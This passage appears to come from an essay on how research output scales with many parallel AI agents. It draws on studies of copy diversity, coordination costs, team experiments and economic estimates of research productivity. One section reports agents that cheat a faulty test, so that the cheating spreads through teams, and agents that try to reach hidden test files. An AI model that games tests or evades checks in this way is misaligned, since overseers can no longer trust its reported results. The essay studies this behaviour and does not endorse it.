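| MMLU-Hard | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| GPQA | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe mixing models as the only change they tested that escapes the ceiling. But β stayed near 0, so mixing raised the ceiling without removing it. The comparison also overstates the benefit of mixing, because Qwen's copies agreed with each other unusually often. On GPQA, a team of only Llama copies had a ceiling of 1.8, the same as the mixed team.

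These numbers may not apply directly to research, because most of the models were small and open-weight and the tasks were questions with short answers. Agreement on the right answer also lowers the measured variety. For example, one model that reasons before answering got 87% of the MMLU-Hard questions right by itself, and a team of five copies had an effective size of 1.02. Some of that overlap comes from shared errors, but much of it comes from the copies all knowing the answer.

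Effective team size measures how much a team gains from averaging or voting. A search with a verifier can gain far more, because one success is enough even if many copies fail in the same way. In the two results from Brown and colleagues, the same 10,000 attempts barely improved the majority vote but contained a correct answer to nearly every problem. Ten thousand copies with a correlation of 0.1 are worth ten independent copies when they vote. They may be worth thousands when software can test each answer, or not much more than one if the model's approach is wrong in every attempt.

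### Do copies have the same ideas?

In research, the copies must also choose what to try. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues had a system generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics in language processing. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8 on a standard measure of text similarity. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, and new ones became rarer as generation went on. Expert reviewers still rated the system's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, at 5.6 against 4.8 out of 10. An idea can therefore look original to a reader who sees it once, even if the model produces it repeatedly.

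Returns diminish quickly in best-of-N search, so losing 95% of the ideas to duplication does less than proportional harm. If idea quality follows a bell curve, the best of 4,000 ideas is about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 is about 2.7. A greater loss would be missing a good idea because it lies outside the model's usual range and no copy proposes it.

Different models may produce much the same range of responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In one example, two models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page. The researchers warned that a team of different models may not be truly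 diverse if the models had similar training.

Similarity scores exaggerate how alike models' responses are. A reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), found that two responses to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject, format and style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remained after allowing for this effect. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, but the rest contained dozens of other comparisons. It is also unclear whether people would give more varied answers, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time and neither the original study nor the reanalysis had a usable set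 of human answers for comparison.

The objection also partly applies to the count of 200 distinct ideas. Some of the 3,800 "duplicates" were probably different ideas in similar words, though that study used a different similarity measure, so the error could be larger or smaller.

Evidence from scientific hypotheses is more relevant, but mixed. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked 12 models from four companies to propose hypotheses that would extend published papers. It reports that the models proposed similar hypotheses, a "hypothesis hivemind" that was as strong in open-weight models as in closed ones. Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses from 26 models with those of the papers' human authors. Hypotheses from models that answer at once clustered together, but those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were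 as diverse as the human authors' hypotheses.

This is good news for anyone who wants copies to explore, but each model in that study proposed only as many hypotheses as the authors had, so we can't tell whether the thousandth copy of one reasoning model would add anything. All 26 models also hardly ever proposed that an expected effect would be absent. People rarely propose this either, in 0.8% of papers, but pooling all 26 models' hypotheses would still have missed nine-tenths of the cases where they did.

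### A society of 936 AI scientists

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the results of a twelve-week trial led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, in which 936 agents chose and carried out their own studies. Human laboratories provided budgets and broad topics. The agents belonged to 35 laboratories, and about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. They produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed one another's work.

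The largest group of studies dealt with continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without it losing what it already knows. The researchers compared 125 of these studies with 166 human papers on the same subject:

| | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

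Most agent studies instead diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves. The gap is large, but the comparison is unfair to the agents because the human papers had all been accepted at leading conferences, which select for novelty, while the agents' work had not been similarly filtered. A fairer comparison matched 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months. Two AI judges that weren't told which studies were human rated the human work only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale, and the agents' work about two points higher for rigour. AI judges' novelty ratings agree poorly with experts', so the true gap could lie anywhere between the results of the two comparisons.

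The trial shows more clearly how copies lose their variety. In controlled tests, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Maier reports that many agents also had the same blind spots as reviewers because they ran on the same families of models. Human scientists also crowd into promising areas and duplicate discoveries, but they don't usually start with identical knowledge.

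### Can anything make copies differ more?

The easiest way to try to make copies find different things is to give them different instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled one measure of how widely the responses varied. The most common idea's share of classifiable responses also fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. The responses varied more in language than in content, and nobody measured their quality. Giving each copy a different specific approach might work better than asking them all to be original, but someone would have to come up with the approaches.

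Changing the training is harder to assess. Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should fix sameness in training so that users don't have to, but they didn't test a way to do it. The diversity of reasoning models' output suggests that training can help, since models learn to reason at length through training. But Bao and colleagues found that models without the final stage of training, which teaches them to follow instructions and please users, were not consistently better at proposing that an effect is absent. Models may seldom propose this because such results are scarce in the published literature. Developers could also fine-tune each copy on different material so that a team contains real specialists, but these studies offer no evidence on how much this would add.

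Some research systems combine several remedies. Station, an environment in which agents choose their own research, runs six agents from three model families. According to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), each agent has a different research style, such as analytical or creative, and is at first isolated from the shared findings. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, reports new results from Station on five mathematical construction problems. These results show that a small mixed team can make discoveries, but showing that the mixture was the reason would require a comparison with six copies of the best model.

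Copies may also diverge without help if they work alone for long enough. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), 13 copies of Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours on identical simulated islands. The software reset the island every hour, but each agent kept its own notes and programs, and the agents took up a variety of activities. They were playing, however, and copies working on a hard research problem might return to the same few approaches.

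Research City is a system that has run about ten thousand research agents in total, assigning them roles as mavericks, followers and skeptics. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) reports that in early results, several groups of agents that never exchanged messages tested the same claim and reached different conclusions. But when the groups were free to choose a subject, they converged on how to build a model by enlarging a smaller trained model.

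## What does it cost to coordinate many agents, and when does it pay?

Copies that work alone often repeat each other's work. If they communicate, they can divide up the tasks and build on each other's results, but communicating takes time and tokens they could have used on the problem.

### Where the cost comes from

The first overhead is dividing the task, and a bad division creates work that a single agent would never have had. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) gives an example from a Minecraft crafting test. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted a wall. A team with a coordinator split the work among three agents, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft the wall. The recipe took no time to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third job was necessary.

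Each agent then needs the information the others have. A single agent has all its earlier work in context, while an agent on a team gets a summary of the others' work that leaves things out and takes tokens to write and read. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents use about as many resources to pass on context as to act on it.

Someone also has to combine the agents' results. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had a lead agent and its workers recreate programs whose code they couldn't see. Adding workers beyond four hardly helped, because more workers split the code into more files for the lead to integrate.

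Finally, agents have to settle disagreements. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, split an eight-step calculation among eight agents, one step each. All ten runs failed because the agents didn't settle whether to round the numbers at every step or once at the end. They discussed rounding in every run but never agreed, because the decision fell between two agents' steps and neither agent was responsible for it.

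### Brooks's law

Human teams have the same problem. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, explains that the benefit of dividing work among N programmers grows in proportion to N, while the effort of coordinating them and merging their work grows with N². New staff also take time to become useful. According to the encyclopedia article *Brooks's law*, Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification".

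The number of possible communication channels grows roughly with the square of the number of people, because each pair can form one. Each of n people can talk to n − 1 others, and each channel connects two people, so there are n(n − 1)/2 channels. Ten people have 45 and a hundred have 4,950.

A simple model shows how this can make a project later. Suppose W hours of work divide perfectly among n agents, but each agent spends c hours keeping up with each teammate. The project takes:

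T = W/n + c(n − 1)

With 100 hours of work and 15 minutes per teammate, the times are:

| Agents | Hours of work each | Hours of coordination each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 | 12.25 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.75 | 9.75 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 9.75 | 12.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 24.75 | 25.75 |

The fastest team has √(W/c) agents, which is 20 here. Adding more agents than that slows the team down, whereas under Amdahl's law extra agents would eventually just stop helping. If communicating with each teammate took a quarter as long, the fastest team would have 40 agents and finish in about five hours.

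Hierarchy reduces the number of communication channels. Suppose there are 111 agents: one coordinator, ten team leads and ten workers under each lead. If everyone could talk to everyone, there would be 6,105 channels. If agents talk only within their own team, and the leads and coordinator talk among themselves, there are 605. If each agent talks only to its immediate superior and subordinates, there are 110, but a message between workers in different teams has to go through three other agents, each of which takes time and may drop a detail.

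In practice, agents don't use every channel. Destefanis and Aste recorded the messages and file use in 1,902 runs with up to 16 agents. The number of messages at first grew almost with the square of team size, but much of that growth came from a round of introductions at the start, and it levelled off in the largest teams as agents switched to broadcasting. Making eight agents coordinate through shared files cut the tokens they wrote by about 42% on a task that needed many messages, but added overhead on a task where the agents already coordinated through files.

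Telling one agent that it was the coordinator didn't reliably improve the team's performance, and the other agents didn't route their messages through it. Anthropic likewise found that appointing a "CEO" made little difference to teams building a computer game. Software that restricts which agents can message each other would presumably have more effect than naming a coordinator.

An agent that broadcasts a message writes it only once, but every other agent still has to read it. *s³* (2026), a paper on training agents to cooperate, notes that N broadcasting agents produce N(N − 1) deliveries, while the space each agent has for them stays the same. If 100 agents each post 1,000 tokens in a round, each has 99,000 tokens to read. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price, that reading costs about $79 per round for all 100 agents together. After ten rounds, each agent has nearly a million tokens of other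 agents' messages to keep track of.

### Teams against single agents

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a final step simply joined their outputs. Centralized teams had a coordinator that assigned work and checked it, decentralized teams debated, and hybrid teams had a coordinator but could also talk among themselves. They tested 260 configurations across nine models and six sets of tasks. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent.

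| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, and their average is almost exactly zero. Teams did better at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while another read the news. They did worse at planning because each step depended on the one before, and messages used up tokens the agents needed for thinking. Coordination added 58% to 515% overhead, depending on the kind of team.

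The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding more agents usually made performance worse. In the later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call this a practical rule for choosing a system rather than a universal principle.

They also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, but only 4.4-fold in teams with a central checker. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Failure rates differed far less, at 63% for independent teams, 54% for centralized teams and 53% for single agents. Central checking therefore prevented most of the additional failures from using a team, but on average it didn't make the team better than one agent.

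*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu et al., 2026) varied team size from one agent to eight. The agents took turns in a three-round discussion of a question, and the first agent then gave the answer. With large models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the team grew. Token use grew with the square of team size, because each agent reread a conversation that grew longer with every agent added. To check whether long conversations alone caused the decline, Li and colleagues used filler to pad all the conversations to the same length, and accuracy still rose and then fell. In the padded discussions of abstract algebra, for example, one model scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

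However, the evidence for the exact shape is weak. Each subject had 17 questions, asked three times, so the fall from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers out of 51. Small models got steadily worse as the team grew, and all the models were old. Discussing exam questions also gives agents little work to divide.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested teams of one to 32 agents on eight web development tasks. They call a team of about eight "optimal" because each agent used the fewest tokens at that size. Total token use kept rising up to 32 agents, however, and an agent can use few tokens because it has little to do. The result therefore doesn't show that eight agents would produce the best program or finish soonest.

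Wu and colleagues also tested a hierarchy modelled on Brooks's "surgical team", in which a coordinator directs a few specialists. It completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for an earlier multi-agent system, but used four times as many tokens. In a comparison with Claude Code, a standard coding agent, the hierarchy completed 86% and Claude Code 82%, but the hierarchy took about a third longer.

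Teams of agents can produce better results without working faster. The teams that Samway and colleagues tested beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. With the main model, they also took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long, partly because lead agents had to wait for their workers. Workers were most useful for investigating how the original program behaved before any agent wrote code. A lead that delegated only this planning stage did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost, and results kept improving as the number of planners grew. Exploration is easy to divide because many agents can look at different things, while one agent keeps the design consistent.

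### When communication pays

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found much larger benefits. The agents were identical and had no leader. They shared a folder containing a log of findings, a record of failed ideas and a table of scores. Each agent had to choose a different approach, and could adopt a teammate's only after seeing that it worked clearly better.

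The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to discover. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents played 25 games. Teams of three communicating agents solved 4.6% of them, as many as 13 independent agents would, and teams of five solved 8%, as many as 33 would. In one game, 64 separate attempts all failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time.

The gains were uneven. Five-agent teams never completed 21 of the 25 games, and communication slightly reduced progress on seven games. Newer, better models such as GPT-6 Astra have since achieved more on the benchmark than teamwork did.

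Two other tasks were closer to research. In the first, agents wrote a program that packs irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents and a previous record of 0.894. In the second, agents compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping it at least 99.4% accurate. After 96 hours, four communicating agents had reduced it to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of the independent agents and 2,461 bytes for the best human version.

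Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a problem takes m discoveries in a row, and X is the time that a given agent needs for a given discovery. Then:

- Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has made every discovery: T = min over agents of (the sum of X over all steps).
- A team moves on as soon as anyone makes the next discovery: T = the sum over all steps of (the smallest X among the agents).

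Suppose a project requires ten discoveries, each taking one agent an hour on average, with a constant chance of success at every moment. A single agent needs ten hours on average. The fastest of five independent agents needs about 6.6 hours, because one agent has to be lucky repeatedly to finish much sooner. A team of five that shares each discovery as it is made needs two hours on average.

The ten discoveries have to come in order, so adding independent copies barely helps. But if each step is a search that agents can share, a team that communicates can finish each step, and so the whole sequence, sooner. It can't shorten a fixed wait, such as a chemical reaction that takes a day.

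In the model, sharing has no overhead and agents keep searching in different directions afterwards. If all five instead follow the same idea after each discovery, the team takes ten hours, longer than five agents that never communicate. Copies that debate have a small effective team size, so they could lose the benefit of sharing in this way.

Park and colleagues say that teams of agents need enough computation to succeed. On the puzzle games, independent agents were ahead until each had written about 400,000 tokens, and teams overtook them only later. When five agents had to share one agent's budget on two of the games, they did worse than a single agent. They say teams also need clear feedback along the way, so that agents know which findings to build on. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the official test runs only at the end, teams of two solved 61% of the tasks,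 and two independent agents solved 62%, counting a task as solved if either succeeded.

These conditions explain much of the conflict between the studies. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, whole teams had an average of 4,800 tokens, about a hundredth of what each of Park's agents needed before communication became worthwhile. Kim's independent teams also had no test to pick the best answer, which made them much weaker than the independent agents in Park's comparison. Difficulty also matters. A single agent solved under 1% of the puzzle games, far below the 45% threshold. Both studies included similar command-line tasks, and neither found much benefit from teams on them.

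Communication also adds little when findings don't build on each other. Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws in 15 software projects and gave them a forum for sharing what they learned. On code that a group of independent agents also searched, the two groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw found. Cyberattack development, weapons design and biology all include some work where findings build on each other and some where they don't, so no single estimate of coordination overhead applies to a whole field.

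### Cheating can spread through a team

A team that copies whatever scores well will also copy ways of fooling the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

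When working alone, 7% of agents running one OpenAI model cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer caught and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw the rejected cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Within three rounds, cheating rose from 11% to 30%. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%. But no agent in these networks cheated on a second problem, and in a separate test Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases. Cheating therefore depends heavily on the model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how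 cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

In a research project, a thousand agents may all build on a result that passes the test but doesn't work, and the team will find out only when someone checks it another way. Large teams therefore need better tests than single agents do, and dangerous projects that can't easily test their products would be especially vulnerable to this false progress. Agents may look for shortcuts even when nobody plants a cheat. In a sealed repeat of their experiment, Destefanis and Aste found that agents tried to reach the hidden test files in four-fifths of runs.

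### Can AI teams coordinate better than people?

AI teams almost entirely avoid one of the two problems behind Brooks's law, the time new staff take to become useful, because a new copy can start with a working agent's context. At Fable 5.2's prices, reading 100,000 tokens of project history costs 80 cents, or two cents if the provider has already stored it.

Written logs also let ideas spread quickly. In the compression task, one agent found a better design and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. In the packing task, an agent rebuilt a teammate's failed method from a message in the log, without reading the code, and made it work. These are single cases, but they show why c, the time spent on each teammate, could be far lower for AI than for people.

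Having the same weights should help copies understand each other, but it also leads them to make the same choices and get in each other's way. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 created a branch of the code with the same name. Identical weights also don't help with facts that only one agent has seen. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option and facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

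Newer models seem to coordinate better. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a game. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes, but in large teams few of these made it into the game, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by hardly touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined shared work with a high rate of accepted changes, and their games, like all the others, were still bad.

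*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on tasks where they lost nothing by helping a teammate, and found that more capable models were not consistently more cooperative. Developers may have to train teamwork directly, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted they would.

Better software can help in the meantime. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents coordinate through a shared workspace instead of through conversation. On four sets of tasks, it did better than systems based on messages or a central coordinator while using less computation, and it kept improving up to 128 agents. That is well above the eight or so agents at which performance peaked in some other studies, but far below the roughly 10,000 that OpenAI has run together on one mathematics problem.

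## What happened when humans put more researchers on a problem?

Teams of thousands of AI agents are too new to have a long record, but governments and companies have been adding human researchers to problems for more than a century. Economists have estimated the parallelization exponent from that experience, and people who forecast AI progress often use their estimates.

### Stepping on toes and fishing out the pond

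The model that most of these economists use comes from Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In its usual modern form, the growth rate of technology, g, is:

g = θ × N^λ × A^(−β)

N is the number of researchers, A is the current level of technology, and θ is a constant for the field. The exponents λ and β represent two reasons why extra research may produce less progress than people expect.

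λ is the parallelization exponent, which is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this the "stepping on toes" effect. The duplication may be accidental, as when two people unknowingly make the same improvement to a printer. It may also be deliberate, as when companies race for a patent that only one of them can get.

The other exponent, β, measures how much harder progress becomes as knowledge grows. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. Past discoveries also make later researchers more productive, an opposite effect called "standing on shoulders". β is the net of these two effects. If it is positive, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth.

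Both effects reduce output per researcher, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences for someone who can run many copies. With a constant number of researchers, the time needed to raise technology from level A₀ to level A₁ is:

T = (A₁^β − A₀^β) / (βθN^λ)

The number of researchers appears only in the denominator, so a thousand times as many researchers reach a fixed goal 1,000^λ times sooner, whatever β is. The value of β determines how much more work the next goal will take. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of β of 3.1 for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015. At that value, each doubling of technology takes almost nine times as much work as the one before.

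λ therefore matters most for a group that wants one particular weapon, while both λ and β matter for a lab that wants to keep improving its models for years.

### A thousand times the researchers

The table shows what the model predicts for a project that would have taken ten years.

| λ | Pace with 1,000 times the researchers | Time for ten years' work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 times | 2.5 years |
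| 0.4 | 16 times | 7.6 months |
| 0.7 | 126 times | 29 days |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 3.7 days |

At λ = 0.4, making progress 1,000 times as fast would take about 32 million times as many researchers. The lower rows also leave out steps with a fixed duration, which Amdahl's law and Trammell's ceiling on useful effort account for.

A thousandfold increase is a realistic case for AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computation grows about tenfold a year. This figure is the product of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for more efficient software, rounded down. If that growth continued for three years and all of it went into running more copies of the same model, there would be a thousand times as many copies. In practice, companies will use much of it to train and run larger models.

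The power law is also an assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an alternative in which growth rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. In that case, going from 1,000 researchers to a million would only double the pace, a smaller gain than in any row of the table.

### Where estimates of the exponent come from

Economists usually estimate λ by comparing a measure of research input, such as spending or the number of scientists, with a measure of output, such as patents or productivity growth. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the results of many such studies and found an average λ of about 0.2, with some signs of publication bias. A literature table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values from 0.10 to 0.85. With a thousand times as many researchers, research would go about twice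 as fast at the lowest value and about 355 times as fast at the highest.

Patent data from individual companies show a similar pattern. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked 45 years of patents to nearly all US companies with employees. When a company raised its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and 0.48% at the end. These figures aren't estimates of cause and effect. They also describe companies individually, so they miss cases in which one company's new patents meant fewer for a rival.

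AI forecasters have to pick a number from this range:

| Source | Exponent | Pace with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and Neves, average of past studies | 0.2 | 4 times |
| Fort and colleagues, patents within companies | 0.26 to 0.48 | 6 to 28 times |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, assumed | 0.75 | 178 times |

The evidence only loosely constrains the exponent. For example, *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses 0.4 to calculate one parameter for software research and 0.14 to calculate another.

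Long-run trends can't establish the value of λ, because they mostly reveal its ratio to β. When the number of researchers and the level of technology both grow at steady rates, the model implies that λ times the growth rate of researchers equals β times the growth rate of technology. Suppose the number of researchers has grown by 6% a year and technology has improved by 2% a year. Then β must be three times λ, but λ = 1 with β = 3 fits as well as λ = 0.4 with β = 1.2. Both versions predict that a thousand times as many researchers would eventually raise technology to about ten times the level it would otherwise have reached. But progress is initially 1,000 times as fast in the first version and 16 times as fast in the second. The evidence is therefore weakest on λ, which determines how soon a result arrives.

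The ratio also helps in judging whether AI that improves AI would make progress accelerate by itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. That implies a ratio above 1, compared with about a third for the whole economy, so the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly in AI software than in general. The rate of improvement varies a lot between kinds of software, however. The same report describes an analysis of algorithms for large datasets in which about a quarter of the types of algorithm doubled in efficiency at least once a year, while almost half hardly improved.

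*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains why better statistics can't easily fix this. It is often unclear who should count as a researcher. For progress in computer chess, one could count the few people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. In a young field, the first group can grow far faster than the second. A field also benefits from techniques developed elsewhere. The chess program Stockfish, for example, improved suddenly in 2020 after its developers adopted neural networks from other fields. Computers for running experiments also become more plentiful over the same years, and an analyst who leaves them out will credit their effect to the researchers.

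As a minimum test, Erdil and colleagues check whether the data can rule out λ = 0, which would mean that adding researchers makes no difference. Often the data can't rule it out. Hardly anyone believes λ is actually 0, so this mainly shows how little information the data contain.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on β is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). For each field, they divided a measure of progress, usually the yearly growth rate, by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated as research spending divided by the pay of highly educated workers. Keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

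Bloom and colleagues' *Online Appendix* (2019) tests whether the results depend on the pay adjustment. These figures assume that the pay of equally able graduates rose one percentage point a year faster than average graduate pay:

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% |
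| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −8.9% or −5.2% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.4% or +2.3% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −2.5% |

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat all roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but it took more and more researchers to sustain that progress. Each crop has two figures because there were two ways to count the relevant research. Cotton is the exception, since its researchers became more productive by one of those counts.

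For medicine, the researchers also compared the number of scientific articles and clinical trials on a disease with the years of life saved. According to an OECD review, they found that a constant supply of research brought steadily smaller improvements.

Output per researcher can fall because ideas are getting harder to find or because a growing field duplicates more work. In the chip example, if λ were 1, harder ideas would explain the whole 18-fold increase in researchers. If λ were 0.4, 18 times as many researchers would make only 3.2 times as much progress. Ideas would have become 3.2 times as hard to find, and duplication would explain the rest of the increase.

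Other economists dispute the finding itself. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, draw mainly on US agriculture, one of the original examples. They object to the assumption that a constant flow of ideas should produce constant percentage growth. Suppose each new seed variety adds one bushel to a field's yield. That is a 2% gain when the field yields 50 bushels, but only 1% when it yields 100. The breeders have then become half as productive by the measure Bloom and colleagues use, although they produce as many varieties as before and each still adds one bushel. The OECD review nonetheless reports that better measures of agricultural technology also show a slowdown, and that changes in climate or pests don't easily explain it.

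Fort and colleagues separate the production of ideas from the growth that follows. Among all US companies, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, as did two measures that give more weight to important patents. Simple patent counts per dollar fell among publicly listed companies, which earlier studies had relied on, but those companies' share of all patents was shrinking. Companies whose patent counts grew faster also became more productive, and this link didn't weaken over time, which suggests that the rise in patents doesn't just reflect more trivial patenting. The growth that patents didn't explain declined, possibly because companies benefit less than before from each other's ideas.

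Patents leave out many ideas, including most of the knowledge that companies keep secret, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier one. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* still describes a pattern across varied fields in which improvements take increasing effort. The dispute matters less for a project with a fixed goal, where β affects how much work remains but not how much faster extra copies finish it.

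### Eroom's law

Drug discovery is the most extreme of the well-documented cases. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total decline of about eightyfold. The paper called this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

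Drug approvals per dollar fell while laboratories were getting much better at working in parallel. Scannell and colleagues note that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let one chemist make perhaps 800 times as many candidate molecules a year. Companies could also test whole libraries of candidates far more cheaply. If the number of candidates had been the main limit on drug discovery, approvals per dollar should have risen sharply.

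They suggest four reasons why approvals fell instead. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies tend to add staff and money without much evidence that either helps, and they rely too heavily on brute-force screening. Only the first closely resembles running out of easy discoveries. Eroom's law probably exaggerates the difficulty of dangerous research, because a group that doesn't need anyone's approval doesn't have to show that its product is safe or better than an old one.

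Duplication may also have contributed. In their online appendix, Bloom and colleagues cite a suggestion that pharmaceutical companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends. A company has little reason to tell competitors what failed. AI agents could avoid that waste by sharing a log of failures if they all worked for the same owner.

By the appendix's measure, research productivity in new drugs fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, but by 2014 it had recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Eroom's Law*, put the turning point around 2010 and attributed most of the recovery to better information, which helped companies decide which projects to pursue. This suggests that AI would help more by improving those decisions than by only adding candidates.

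### When several people discover the same thing

Simultaneous discovery is the most direct evidence that researchers duplicate each other's work. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by two or more people. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (Merton, 1961) examines 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two people or groups, 51 involved three, and two involved nine.

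Duplication still happens in well-organized industries. Siemens filed a US patent application for a medical scanner in 2013, and the patent office rejected most of its claims because of an application by Philips. But lists of such cases can't show how common duplication is, because a scientist who learns that someone else has published first may abandon the work, and nobody records it.

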